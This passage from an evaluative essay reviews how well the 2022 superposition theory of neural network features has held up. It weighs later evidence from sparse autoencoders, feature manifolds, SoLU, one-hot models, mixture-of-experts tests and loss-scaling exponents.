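The SAE might create clusters that the model does not have. Bricken and colleagues raised this worry about "the" in physics texts. The model might store "the" and "physics" as separate features, and the sparsity penalty might push the SAE to combine them.

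The sparsity penalty could lead an SAE to learn a single feature that combines "the" and "physics". Let u be the direction for "the" and v the direction for "physics", both of length 1 and at right angles. When both features are fully active, the activation vector is u + v. An SAE with separate entries for u and v reconstructs this vector with a strength of 1 on each, for a sparsity penalty of 2α. An SAE with one entry in the direction $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs it with a single strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41α. Both reconstructions are perfect, so an SAE with spare entries can lower its loss by adding the combined feature.

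Now let w be a perpendicular direction for "mathematics". The combined entry for "the" in mathematics is $(u+w)/\sqrt2$, and its similarity to the physics entry is

$$\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{u+w}{\sqrt2}=\frac12$$

The two entries are 60 degrees apart, although the model's three features are perpendicular. A larger dictionary could hold more such combinations. Both splitting and clustering could therefore appear in a model whose features are all perpendicular.

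Bricken and colleagues thought the model did have combined features to some extent, such as one for "the" in physics text. If the model stored "the" and "physics" separately, it could only add their effects when scoring possible next tokens. A combined feature can raise the scores of particular nouns by more than that sum. We can therefore test whether the SAE created a combined feature or found it in the model by examining the SAE's direction for "the" in physics. If that direction is just the sum of a general "the" direction and a general physics direction, the SAE probably created the feature. If it contains something extra that affects the output, the model probably has the combined feature.

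SAEs may create the clusters themselves, which weakens everything that follows about directions found by SAEs. This matters less for experiments in which the true features are known in advance.

### The explanations offered in 2023

Bricken and colleagues offered three explanations for the clusters and said that more than one could be true. Related features might be active together, or they might have similar effects on the output, which the researchers suspected was the more important reason. The third explanation was that features might not be one-dimensional, in which case a cluster might be a set of samples from a continuous surface or curve, which they called a feature manifold.

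The 2022 paper already covered correlated activity. In its experiments, features that occur together stayed at right angles unless the model was short of space, so those results can explain the clusters only if the one-layer model was short of space too.

The idea about similar effects was new, as Bricken and colleagues pointed out. The toy model is trained only to reproduce each feature at the output, so two features can't share an effect.

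The idea of multidimensional features is harder to date. The 2022 paper briefly mentions continuous features, such as one that occurs at different rotations. It also refers to an appendix called "What about Multidimensional Features?", but neither the September 2022 version nor the current web page includes it. The authors had evidently thought about such features before they saw any clusters, but they published no prediction about them that later work could test.

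### Testing the idea of similar effects

The base64 features for letters and digits give this idea some support. They respond mostly to different tokens, so they should seldom be active together. In the toy model, features that never occurred together had opposite directions, but these two have similar directions. They do share an effect, since both make further base64 more likely. Correlated activity on the same token therefore seems a poor explanation for their similarity.

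However, in a one-layer model, similar directions and similar effects come as a package. Apart from a normalization step, a fixed matrix U turns the neurons' activations into a contribution to the score of each token. If two features have directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, their effects differ by

$$Ud_1-Ud_2=U(d_1-d_2)$$

which is small whenever the directions are close, unless U stretches that particular difference a great deal. Any cause of clustering would therefore also produce features with similar effects. To test the explanation, researchers would have to start from pairs with similar effects, include pairs that are rarely active together, and see whether their directions are closer than those of other pairs.

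Measuring the effects is also difficult, because similar features can look different when compared by their effects on every token in the vocabulary. Bricken and colleagues compared features from two separately trained models and found a pair whose activity had a correlation of 0.98. Both fired on abbreviations of a journal's name in citations and predicted the full stop that follows. But the correlation between their effects across the vocabulary was negative, because the full stop was the only token that either feature strongly promoted, and the rest of their effects were interference.

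The clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet confirmed that related features have similar directions, but they don't show why. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from halfway through the model, where a feature influences the output only through many later layers. Their result is about equally likely whether the cause is similar effects or correlated activity, since either would put features with related meanings close together.

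### Deriving the arrangement from correlations in text

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) worked out the correlation explanation in detail in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They kept the toy model's network, including its ReLU, but replaced the artificial data with real text. The features were the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as prepositions. Each of the roughly 1.6 million training examples recorded which of those words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. As in 2022, the researchers knew the true features, but the correlations between them now came from the text.

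Their central idea is that interference can help. Take two features that always occur together with the same strength x, and a network with one dimension. If both features have weight $1/\sqrt2$, the hidden value is

$$h=\frac{x}{\sqrt2}+\frac{x}{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2\,x$$

and each output is $h/\sqrt2=x$, which is exactly right. Each feature gets half of its value from its partner. This is the arrangement that Tom McGrath found for independent features, where it causes errors whenever one feature occurs alone. Here neither ever does.

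The arrangement also uses smaller weights. The two squared weights add up to 1, whereas giving each feature its own dimension would require a total of 2. More generally, a linear network can exploit correlations by keeping only the m combinations of features that vary most, and its squared weights then add up to m. A network that stores every feature at full length and uses the ReLU to filter out interference needs a total close to the number of features. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favors the arrangement based on correlations.

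Prieto and colleagues first tried this on 12 artificial features whose correlations form a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, which was a new geometry. With six to ten, it arranged them in the opposed pairs described in 2022, and with 12, it gave each feature its own direction.

On real text, a network with 200 dimensions grouped its words by meaning, with clusters such as sports and proper names. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay.

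The network's directions for the names of the months formed a circle. January shares blocks of text with December and February more often than with August, and a standard analysis of the word counts gives the same circle without a network. Words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they occur with, so the presence of "December" helped the network recover "Christmas".

The ReLU also filtered interference. The network recovered "Beatles" better in context than alone in 81% of the test examples containing the word, because other words about the band added to the signal. When those words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading. At 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words well enough to pass the researchers' threshold, and another 4,073 words passed only with a nonlinear readout.

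These results explain clusters and circles that others had already reported in language models. But the circle of months came from the text, not from the researchers, and they obtained their main results again on a second collection of web text. By Worrall's standard, this is use-novel support for the correlation explanation. The support is weaker than it could be because the researchers chose the number of dimensions and the weight decay, and the structure appears only at some settings.

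The experiment also shows that the faulty assumption in 2022 was about the data. The network is the same, so the even spacing came from data in which features were independent or correlated only in simple ways. Clusters are compatible with superposition, and the 2022 researchers could have found them with their own network and a set of Wikipedia articles.

This setting still differs from a language model because it counts two words' features as active together whenever both words appear in the same block of 20 lines. An SAE on a language model records which features are active at each token, and features for base64 letters and base64 digits are seldom active on the same token. Correlations within a block therefore can't directly explain why those two features have similar directions. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is deliberately simple and that they can't fully explain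 when each way of handling interference dominates.

The correlation theory predicts when clusters should form, which the suggestions of 2023 did not. Widening a layer should weaken them, and stronger weight decay should bring them back. Different groups should also lose their structure at different widths. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, the months became perpendicular while the first ten Roman numerals were still arranged in order. Researchers could test these predictions on language models that differ only in width or weight decay.

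### Circles, curves and continuous features

The idea of feature manifolds has the longest list of apparent successes. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The paper presents this work as developing earlier speculation about feature manifolds, so the general idea came before the finding.

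But the idea was broad, and researchers had already found circles in small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Engels and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, represents positions in a text along a helix. By October 2023, it was therefore fairly safe to predict that some features have more than one dimension.

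Shai and colleagues made a riskier prediction in 2024. They trained a transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. From theory, they predicted that the transformer would represent the probabilities of the next token in a specific fractal pattern, and then they found it. However, the prediction relied on the structure of the data rather than on superposition, and it concerned another toy setting.

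In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a task that requires a language model to count characters. The model represents the count along a curve, and the researchers confirmed the curve's role by intervening on it. The 2023 suggestion was consistent with such a curve but gave no reason to expect one for character counts in particular.

The manifold idea does better as an explanation of feature splitting. Suppose a model represents some quantity as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE approximates each point using the nearest of N evenly spaced directions. The largest squared error is

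$$\sin^2(\pi/N)$$

The error is about 0.067 for 12 directions, spaced 30 degrees apart, and 0.017 for 24, spaced 15 degrees apart. Doubling the number of directions cuts the error to about a quarter, so a larger SAE always gains a little from splitting the circle further. But if the model used only 12 separate points on the circle, the error would reach zero at 12 entries, and there would be no reason to split further. One way to tell a continuous feature from a set of discrete ones is therefore to check whether the family of features stops splitting.

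Bricken and colleagues suggested in passing that manifolds might account for the continued splitting in their one-layer model. In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported a study of Llama 3.1 8B that supports this. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* treats SAE directions as local fragments that researchers can reassemble into manifolds, and *Belief Manifolds and How to Steer Along Them* (2026) summarizes the result as SAE features tiling manifolds. The suggestion was tentative, but it came more than two years before the study and was about a different model. This is probably the best success of the manifold idea so far.

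### When a circle is not a continuous feature

A circle alone doesn't show that a feature is continuous. In Prieto and colleagues' word-count network, the months are 12 separate yes-or-no features that form a circle only because of which words they occur with. The researchers distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which record a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate.

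The researchers built examples of value coding that correlations in the data could not explain. One network learned the relative positions of the 1,000 largest US cities, for instance that Seattle is northwest of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. The network still developed directions for the two coordinates, and a linear probe trained on some cities placed the others correctly on the map. Keeping only these directions reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only these directions reduced it to 22%. A network trained on modular addition gave a similar result, with the values arranged in a circle.

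So a circle can have at least two causes, and only value coding needs a feature with more than one dimension. The circle of months in a language model could have either cause, or both if the model uses the correlations it learned from text to calculate with dates.

Ivanov and colleagues draw a related distinction between incidental and structural interference. Interference may be incidental, as when marine biology and abstract algebra share dimensions only because they rarely appear together, or structural, as when the days of the week share them because the model has to represent their order. They illustrate structural interference by placing "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in a triangle and "heads" and "tails" on a line at right angles to it. But the 2022 toy model produced the same triangle from three unrelated features, so a researcher can't tell from the shape alone which kind of interference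 produced it.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic test of such shapes, supports a similar conclusion. The researchers studied how three language models, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3.1 8B, add and multiply two-digit numbers. Others had already reported that these models represent numbers on a helix. For each concept, such as a carry or the last digit of the answer, the researchers tested whether the activations formed a particular shape and whether that shape belonged to the concept itself.

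In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21. A circle found for the last digit might therefore belong to this intermediate product. To check, the researchers listed the related concepts in advance, removed their directions from the activations and fitted the shape again. If the evidence for the shape increased, they counted the shape as the concept's own; otherwise, they counted it as inherited.

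In the 338 comparisons with the strongest support, the best shape was always either a torus or a helix whose radius changes with the number. But of 1,330 verdicts on ownership, 81% were "inherited" and 19% were "owned". Changing an inherited shape affected the answer about as often as changing an owned one, so inherited shapes are not useless to the model. The verdict also depends on which related concepts the researchers listed, and "inherited" is the expected result for a quantity such as the last digit. Still, the inherited verdicts show that several probes can find the same structure.

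Accepting that some features are manifolds makes the geometry easier to explain, but it weakens the best evidence that features outnumber dimensions, which is the count of directions that recur across SAEs. Some of the directions that two SAEs share may be pieces of the same curve rather than separate features.

Theories other than superposition also account for such curves. Kumar and colleagues mention one that predicts them from a continuous match between a concept and its representation, and another that derives them from symmetries in the statistics of language. As they describe these theories, neither requires more features than dimensions.

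### Whether hedging protects the theory

A defender of the 2022 theory can fairly reply that the clusters do not refute it, because "Toy Models of Superposition" said before the clusters were found that its geometry might not carry over to real models. The paper gave the irregularity of real features as the reason, and this turned out to be correct.

Suppose a rival view gives evenly spaced features in a real network a probability of 0.5. If the 2022 paper had given them 0.9, finding clusters instead would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, against the theory. If it had given them 0.5, the ratio would have been 1. The paper's hedged prediction is closer to the second case. But then finding evenly spaced features would also have had a ratio of 1, so it could not have counted as a success for the theory.

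Still, Bricken and colleagues' account of their starting picture suggests that some of the same researchers had relied on the toy geometry more than the published doubt implies, since they needed the new data to persuade them that something important was missing. The clusters also count against the conditional forecast that features active in the same kind of text would be nearly perpendicular, as far as SAE directions can be trusted here.

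A larger problem is that the explanations added since 2022 together allow opposed pairs, right angles, clusters and continuous curves. If a theory allows any of these in any network, finding one of them does not support it. The pairs and pentagons were the most exact results of 2022, and without them the theory makes few predictions about arrangement that a measurement could contradict.

The correlation theory restores some of that content because it ties each arrangement to conditions that researchers can control. If they trained two language models that differed only in weight decay, and related features were no closer together in the model with more weight decay, the result would be strong evidence against the theory.

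## Checking the claims about building models without superposition

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues expected that designers could build networks without superposition, though these would perform much worse. They easily removed superposition from their toy models by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

The penalty works by making the network drop features. Leaving out a rare feature with importance I and density p adds about Ip/3 to the reconstruction loss. Storing it in its own neuron, with a direction of length 1, adds about λp/2 to the penalty, because an active feature has an average value of 1/2. Keeping the feature therefore lowers the total loss only if I is greater than 3λ/2. If the feature's direction is spread evenly over four neurons, the penalty and the threshold both double. Raising λ therefore removes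 the least important features first and, among equally important features, those that share neurons.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also cites the sharp transitions in its models as a reason to hope that designers could eliminate superposition completely instead of only reducing it, since every model might have a regime without any. In the example with two equally important features, overlap stops helping as soon as the density rises above 4/7. But the network crosses that boundary because the features become more common, and the designers of a language model can't make Martin Luther King come up in more than half of all tokens.

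### SoLU and the cost in performance

The researchers already had evidence of the cost when they made this forecast. In June 2022, eleven weeks before the toy-model paper, many of the same people had published a study of a new activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in a transformer's MLP layers with

$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x)$$

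The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each activation by its softmax share, which leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps most of its activation, while one spread over many neurons shrinks.

SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU, which rescales the activations to a standard size. With this change, models with up to about 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons per model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share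 of neurons they could explain from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

The LayerNorm probably reintroduced superposition. It rescales each activation vector to a standard size, so a spread-out feature that SoLU had shrunk could return at full strength. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, especially at weak activations, though this check was informal and not blinded. The team later added a note that it had lost confidence in its measure of interpretability, which used only each neuron's strongest activations.

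Elhage and colleagues considered the drop and recovery in performance the first real, if circumstantial, evidence for superposition, because performance fell when SoLU suppressed features that share neurons and returned when the LayerNorm restored them. But they had added the LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, which could explain the recovery without superposition. The likelihood ratio is therefore only a little above 1. The result can't confirm the September forecast of a large loss in performance, because the forecasters knew of it beforehand. It also doesn't test their forecast that a small reduction in superposition would barely hurt performance, since superposition may only have moved into smaller activations.

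### Clean neurons at no extra loss

In November 2022, it briefly seemed that neurons could each respond to a single feature without making the network perform worse. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 rare features into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix, then trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover the features. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response, summed over all the features presented one at a time.

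Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, produced networks with the same loss but very different neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. Starting the neurons' biases near −1 led to mostly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate tested.

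This network had twice as many neurons as features, whereas under the superposition hypothesis real networks have fewer neurons than features. When Jermyn and colleagues used between 256 and 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse. Bricken and colleagues, including Jermyn, later reported that experiments on more realistic tasks suggested the equal losses were specific to the original task.

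The same experiment also weakens the hope based on sharp transitions. As Jermyn and colleagues made the features more common, monosemantic neurons became fewer and weaker while heavily polysemantic ones grew, with "no sign of a sharp phase transition". The abrupt changes seen in 2022 may therefore occur only in some toy models.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition, going as far as one-hot activations, where only one neuron can be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

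They explained the result with a network whose one neuron either fires or doesn't. Exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, is present at a time, and each determines the next token. Like a language model, the network is trained on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct token.

If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token with certainty in a quarter of cases, with zero loss. In the other three quarters it splits its prediction among three tokens, for a loss of ln 3, so the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the network does better when its only neuron is polysemantic.

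Squared error gives a different answer. If the network divides its prediction evenly among k tokens, one of them correct, the squared errors add up to

$$\left(1-\frac1k\right)^2+(k-1)\frac{1}{k^2}=1-\frac1k$$

| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 3/4 |
| A | (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 1/2 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 1/2 |

The tie in the last column is no accident of the number four. Suppose there are N equally common features and m neurons, exactly one of which fires each time, and neuron j serves $k_j$ features. The two losses are

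$$\text{cross-entropy}=\sum_j\frac{k_j}{N}\ln k_j,\qquad \text{squared error}=\sum_j\frac{k_j}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{k_j}\right)=1-\frac{m}{N}$$

Squared error doesn't depend on how the network groups the features. With 100 features and ten neurons, it is 0.9 whether each neuron serves ten features or nine neurons serve one each and the tenth serves the other 91. Cross-entropy is about 2.3 in the first case and 4.1 in the second. Because it uses a logarithm, cross-entropy is much higher when the correct token gets a probability of 1/91 instead of 1/10, while squared error is almost the same for both.

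If one feature is slightly more common than the others, different arrangements can minimize the two losses. For example, when A occurs 31% of the time and B, C and D occur 23% each, squared error is lower if the neuron serves A alone (0.46 against 0.49), but cross-entropy is lower if it serves A and B together (0.69 against 0.76).

The 2022 toy model used squared error, which gave little reason to expect that networks might prefer confusing two features to dropping one of them. Tom McGrath's solution, which put two features in the same direction, hinted at this because it had exactly the same loss as dropping one. The preference would have appeared only with a different loss function. It is why Bricken and colleagues gave up on designing a fully monosemantic language model and turned to sparse autoencoders.

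### What the failure refuted

This failure does not refute the superposition hypothesis. The argument against one-hot training assumes there are more useful features than neurons, which is also why networks are supposed to need superposition. With 100 features and 100 neurons, each feature could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero.

The inference that removing superposition makes neurons monosemantic was wrong. The 2022 paper discussed superposition and polysemanticity together, as phases that a designer might move a model out of, and described a monosemantic model as the result of removing superposition. The inference depended on using squared error in place of a language model's loss. The example shows that this substitution can change which solution is best, so other toy-model results that depend on a close comparison of losses deserve some suspicion too.

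Features A and B share a single dimension in the example, but this is not superposition under the definition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey. That definition requires that some stated decoder can recover the features from the activations. No decoder can separate A from B when the neuron responds identically to both, so the network represents only "A or B". The case for calling it superposition is stronger under the looser wording of 2022, because a larger network would presumably give A and B a neuron each, which makes them separate features.

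The forecast that designers could remove superposition therefore came true, but it deserves little credit. One-hot activations rule out superposition by construction, so any theory would have predicted that they would work. Removing superposition was meant to produce models with a neuron for each feature, and that did not happen.

Researchers are still trying to design readable models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, for example, describes language models trained with sparse weights, whose circuits researchers can follow down to individual neurons. The method trains new models from scratch, so it can't make an existing model readable. The result doesn't contradict Bricken and colleagues' conclusion, because a model can have readable circuits without every neuron being monosemantic.

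### Polysemantic neurons by accident

One-hot networks have polysemantic neurons because they are short of neurons. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can also form in networks that have enough. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, they studied networks that could have given every feature its own perpendicular direction. Random starting weights can tie several features to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparsity can then keep them there. The team established this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

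A simple calculation shows why spare neurons don't prevent such accidents. If each of n features settled on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs sharing a neuron would be

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs, even though at least 900 neurons would be empty. Doubling the number of neurons would only halve the number of shared pairs. In Jermyn and colleagues' networks, the learning rate determined how many neurons were polysemantic, which also suggests that the course of training matters as well as the number of neurons.

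Some apparent cases may not involve unrelated concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money might be responding to the word itself.

In 2022 one could still argue that superposition was the best explanation for polysemantic neurons. A polysemantic neuron is now only weak evidence for superposition, because a shortage of neurons under cross-entropy loss, accidents of training and shared words could also produce one.

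### The mixture-of-experts forecast in a toy model

The 2022 forecast that mixture-of-experts models have less superposition went untested for about three years. The first direct test, *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025), extended the toy model by giving each expert its own small version of the network and training a router to choose which experts handle each input. It compared a dense network, which uses all its dimensions for every input, with three mixtures that had the same total number of dimensions.

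| Network | Experts | Dimensions per expert | Experts used per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Mixture | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Mixture | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixture | 20 | 1 | 5 |

All four networks had to store 100 equally important features. The researchers measured features per dimension by summing the squared lengths of the feature directions, weighting each expert by how often the router used it. A value above 1 indicates superposition. The dense network had the highest value. The value fell as the number of experts rose, and the mixtures stayed close to 1. In separate experiments with two or three features, the dense networks showed the sharp transitions seen in 2022, while the mixtures mostly changed gradually.

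Elhage and colleagues predicted this outcome, but it has another possible explanation. The experts get narrower as their number rises, and a narrower expert has less room for overlapping directions. In one dimension, a network can keep two features distinguishable by pointing them in opposite directions. In two dimensions, it can arrange five features as a pentagon, which is 2.5 features per dimension. Part of the decline could therefore come from dividing the space into small pieces rather than from the router.

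The comparison also differs from the one in the original argument, where a mixture has more neurons than a dense network for the same amount of computation. In this test the models had the same total size, so the mixtures used only a fifth or a quarter of their dimensions on each input. The dense network had a lower loss throughout, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a mixture that would need no superposition, with a separate expert for each combination of features that can occur together. For 100 features with at most five active at once, this would take about 75 million experts. A practical mixture has to let features share experts, and how much superposition remains depends on how well the router can group them. The toy features occurred independently, so the router had no natural groups to find. Real text should have more of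 these groups, such as German text or scientific papers.

### Tests on language models

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) then compared small language models in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, each with five layers, on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. Both models used the same number of parameters per token. They compared the models' third layers using a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one list of features for two models and gives each feature a direction in both.

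The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 that belonged mainly to the dense model and 910 that belonged mainly to the mixture. The dense model therefore had about 22,200 features and the mixture about 19,900, a difference of roughly 10%. The features specific to the dense model were also rarer than the shared ones, as expected if a dense model uses superposition to fit in rare features.

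The counts are uncertain, however, so a 10% difference between them is weak evidence. The method classifies a feature as shared if its directions have similar lengths in the two models, but some of these features pointed in exactly opposite directions. The researchers also had to adjust the crosscoder because settings from earlier work did not suit models trained separately, and they left checking what the features mean to later research.

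The largest test used models that other people had built for ordinary use. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) studied six mixture-of-experts models and six dense models, using 58 concepts such as nouns, LaTeX fractions and function definitions in code. For each concept, they trained probes that could read only a set number of neurons, from 1 to 64. If one neuron is enough to detect the concept, the model probably has a neuron devoted to it. If accuracy keeps rising as the probe reads more neurons, the concept is spread across several neurons.

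Unlike the dense models, the mixture-of-experts models often did nearly as well with one neuron as with many. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all seven billion. Models with sparser routing also had cleaner neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts in each layer, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8.

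These results are probably too favorable to the mixtures, because Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer for each concept and, in a mixture, the best expert. OLMoE-1B-7B has about a million neurons in its experts, three times as many as OLMo-7B has in its MLP layers, so the search has more chances to find a clean neuron. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. They began with 5,000 tokens per concept, so an average Qwen expert would have received about 310, with about 80 set aside for the final score. With samples that small, choosing the best of 6,144 experts will pick some that scored well by chance. Mixtral has only 256 experts, each with about four times as many tokens, so the method could account for part of the trend with sparser routing.

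The filtering can also change the proportion of tokens that have the concept. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. If 95% of an expert's tokens have the concept, a probe that labels every token as having it gets an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron activations. A fairer comparison would use the same proportion for every expert, choose the expert on one set of tokens, and score it on another.

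Even with those corrections, the test would measure polysemanticity rather than superposition, and the one-hot experiments showed that a model can have polysemanticity without superposition. Someone who had never heard of superposition might also expect cleaner neurons in an expert that sees only a narrow range of text. The forecast was early, had a stated reason and was right about the direction in all three tests, but it seems to warrant a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

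Elhage and colleagues explained the modest performance of mixture-of-experts models up to 2022 by saying that a dense model already gets much of the benefit of extra neurons by sharing the ones it has, which leaves less for a mixture to gain. By 2026, Herbst and colleagues could describe mixtures as the dominant choice for scaling up language models. The theory accommodated the earlier performance, but it could accommodate the later success nearly as well because it never specified how much a mixture should gain.

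## Checking the claims about loss scaling, adversarial examples and memorization

Most of the evidence so far comes from SAEs, crosscoders or probes, so it depends on choices researchers made when building those tools. A language model's loss, a classifier's errors under adversarial attack and a network's performance on new data are easier to measure. Researchers have used the toy model to explain all three, so the theory can also be checked against results that don't depend on the choice of dictionary.

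### From crowded directions to lower loss

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's loss falls as a power law with model size, meaning the loss is roughly proportional to the size raised to a negative power. A later theory can't count as a prediction of the power law, but it might explain the exponent.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy models with up to 10,240 features of different frequencies and varied the width m, the number of dimensions. They controlled superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay made the network drop the rarer features. A reversed version pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, which made the network keep them all.

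If the network keeps only the m most common features, its loss comes from the ones it drops. Feature i occurs with frequency $p_i$ and has a value between 0 and 2 when active, with an average square of 4/3, so

$$L=\frac43\sum_{i>m}p_i$$

If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$ with α above 1, this sum falls roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$, so the exponent depends on the data. For other frequency patterns, the loss doesn't follow a power law.

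If the network keeps all n features, its loss comes from interference, which grows with the square of each overlap $W_i\cdot W_j$. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared entries of $W^TW$ add up to at least $n^2/m$. Of these entries, n are a direction's product with itself and equal 1. Subtracting them and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives

$$\text{average squared overlap}\;\geq\;\frac{n^2/m-n}{n(n-1)}=\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}\approx\frac1m$$

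when n is much larger than m. The same expression appears in the Welch bound, a 1974 result about the largest overlap, which Liu and colleagues use in their argument. With 50,000 directions, the minimum is about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Doubling the width halves the interference, however common or rare the features are.

The trained toy models behaved this way. With strong superposition, the loss fell as a power of $1/m$, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency patterns. The exponent rose above 1 only when frequencies fell very steeply, with α above about 1.5.

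### The exponents of real language models

To test this on real models, Liu and colleagues used four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature, and took its direction from the matrix that scores possible next tokens. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

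$$L=\frac{C}{m^{a}}+L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a family of models described in 2022, they took a published exponent of 0.35 for the number of parameters. The number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52, so the exponent for width is 2.52 × 0.35, or 0.88 ± 0.06.

The power law and the Chinchilla exponent were therefore already known, while the overlaps and the width exponent for the four open families were new measurements. The overlaps add little evidence, because every language model in the study has more tokens than dimensions, and random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m.

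The exponent is more informative. Token frequencies fall with an α close to 1, so a network that dropped its rarer features would have an exponent close to zero (about α − 1). The measured value clearly fits the crowded version of the toy model better than the uncrowded one. The derivation also has no free parameter that could be fitted to the losses, so the result is use-novel by Worrall's standard, but it is not a dated prediction because the derivation and the fit appeared in the same paper.

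Other theories also give an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues mention one in which many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, so averaging over more of them reduces the error as 1/m. They argue that this applies mainly to models with excess capacity. Larger language models are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. Given these alternatives, a likelihood ratio of about 2 seems fair.

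Liu and Gore (2026) have since made a bolder claim in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They propose that the exponents of current models are fixed, and that changing the architecture or data alters only the coefficients, such as C in the formula above. They published this before its "full verification", so later measurements can test it. But they also hope to find better "universality classes" with other exponents, so a model that broke the rule might be assigned to a new class instead of being counted as evidence against the claim.

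### A minimum width for the 1/m law

The 1/m law has a limit even in the toy model. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, September 2026) reported that a narrow network splits equally common features into two groups. It gives the features in one group directions of substantial length and barely represents the rest, although it still stores more features than it has dimensions. As the network gets wider, the barely represented group shrinks until every feature has a direction. The loss falls as 1/m only beyond that critical width, and below it, extra width reduces the loss much less.

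The critical width comes from comparing two costs. Suppose E of the n features are active on average. Dropping a feature costs an amount proportional to E/n, whatever the width. Keeping it costs an amount proportional to

$$\frac{E^2}{nm}\log\frac nE$$

because the other active features interfere with it. The two costs are comparable when m is proportional to $E\log(n/E)$. With 10,000 features, going from 50 active features to 100 raises the critical width by a factor of about 1.7.

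If we write p for the density E/n, this becomes $np\log(1/p)$, the compressed sensing limit that Elhage and colleagues quoted in 2022 for the number of features a network can recover. This is also the point at which training stops storing every feature, so the formula succeeds, though only in the 2022 model.

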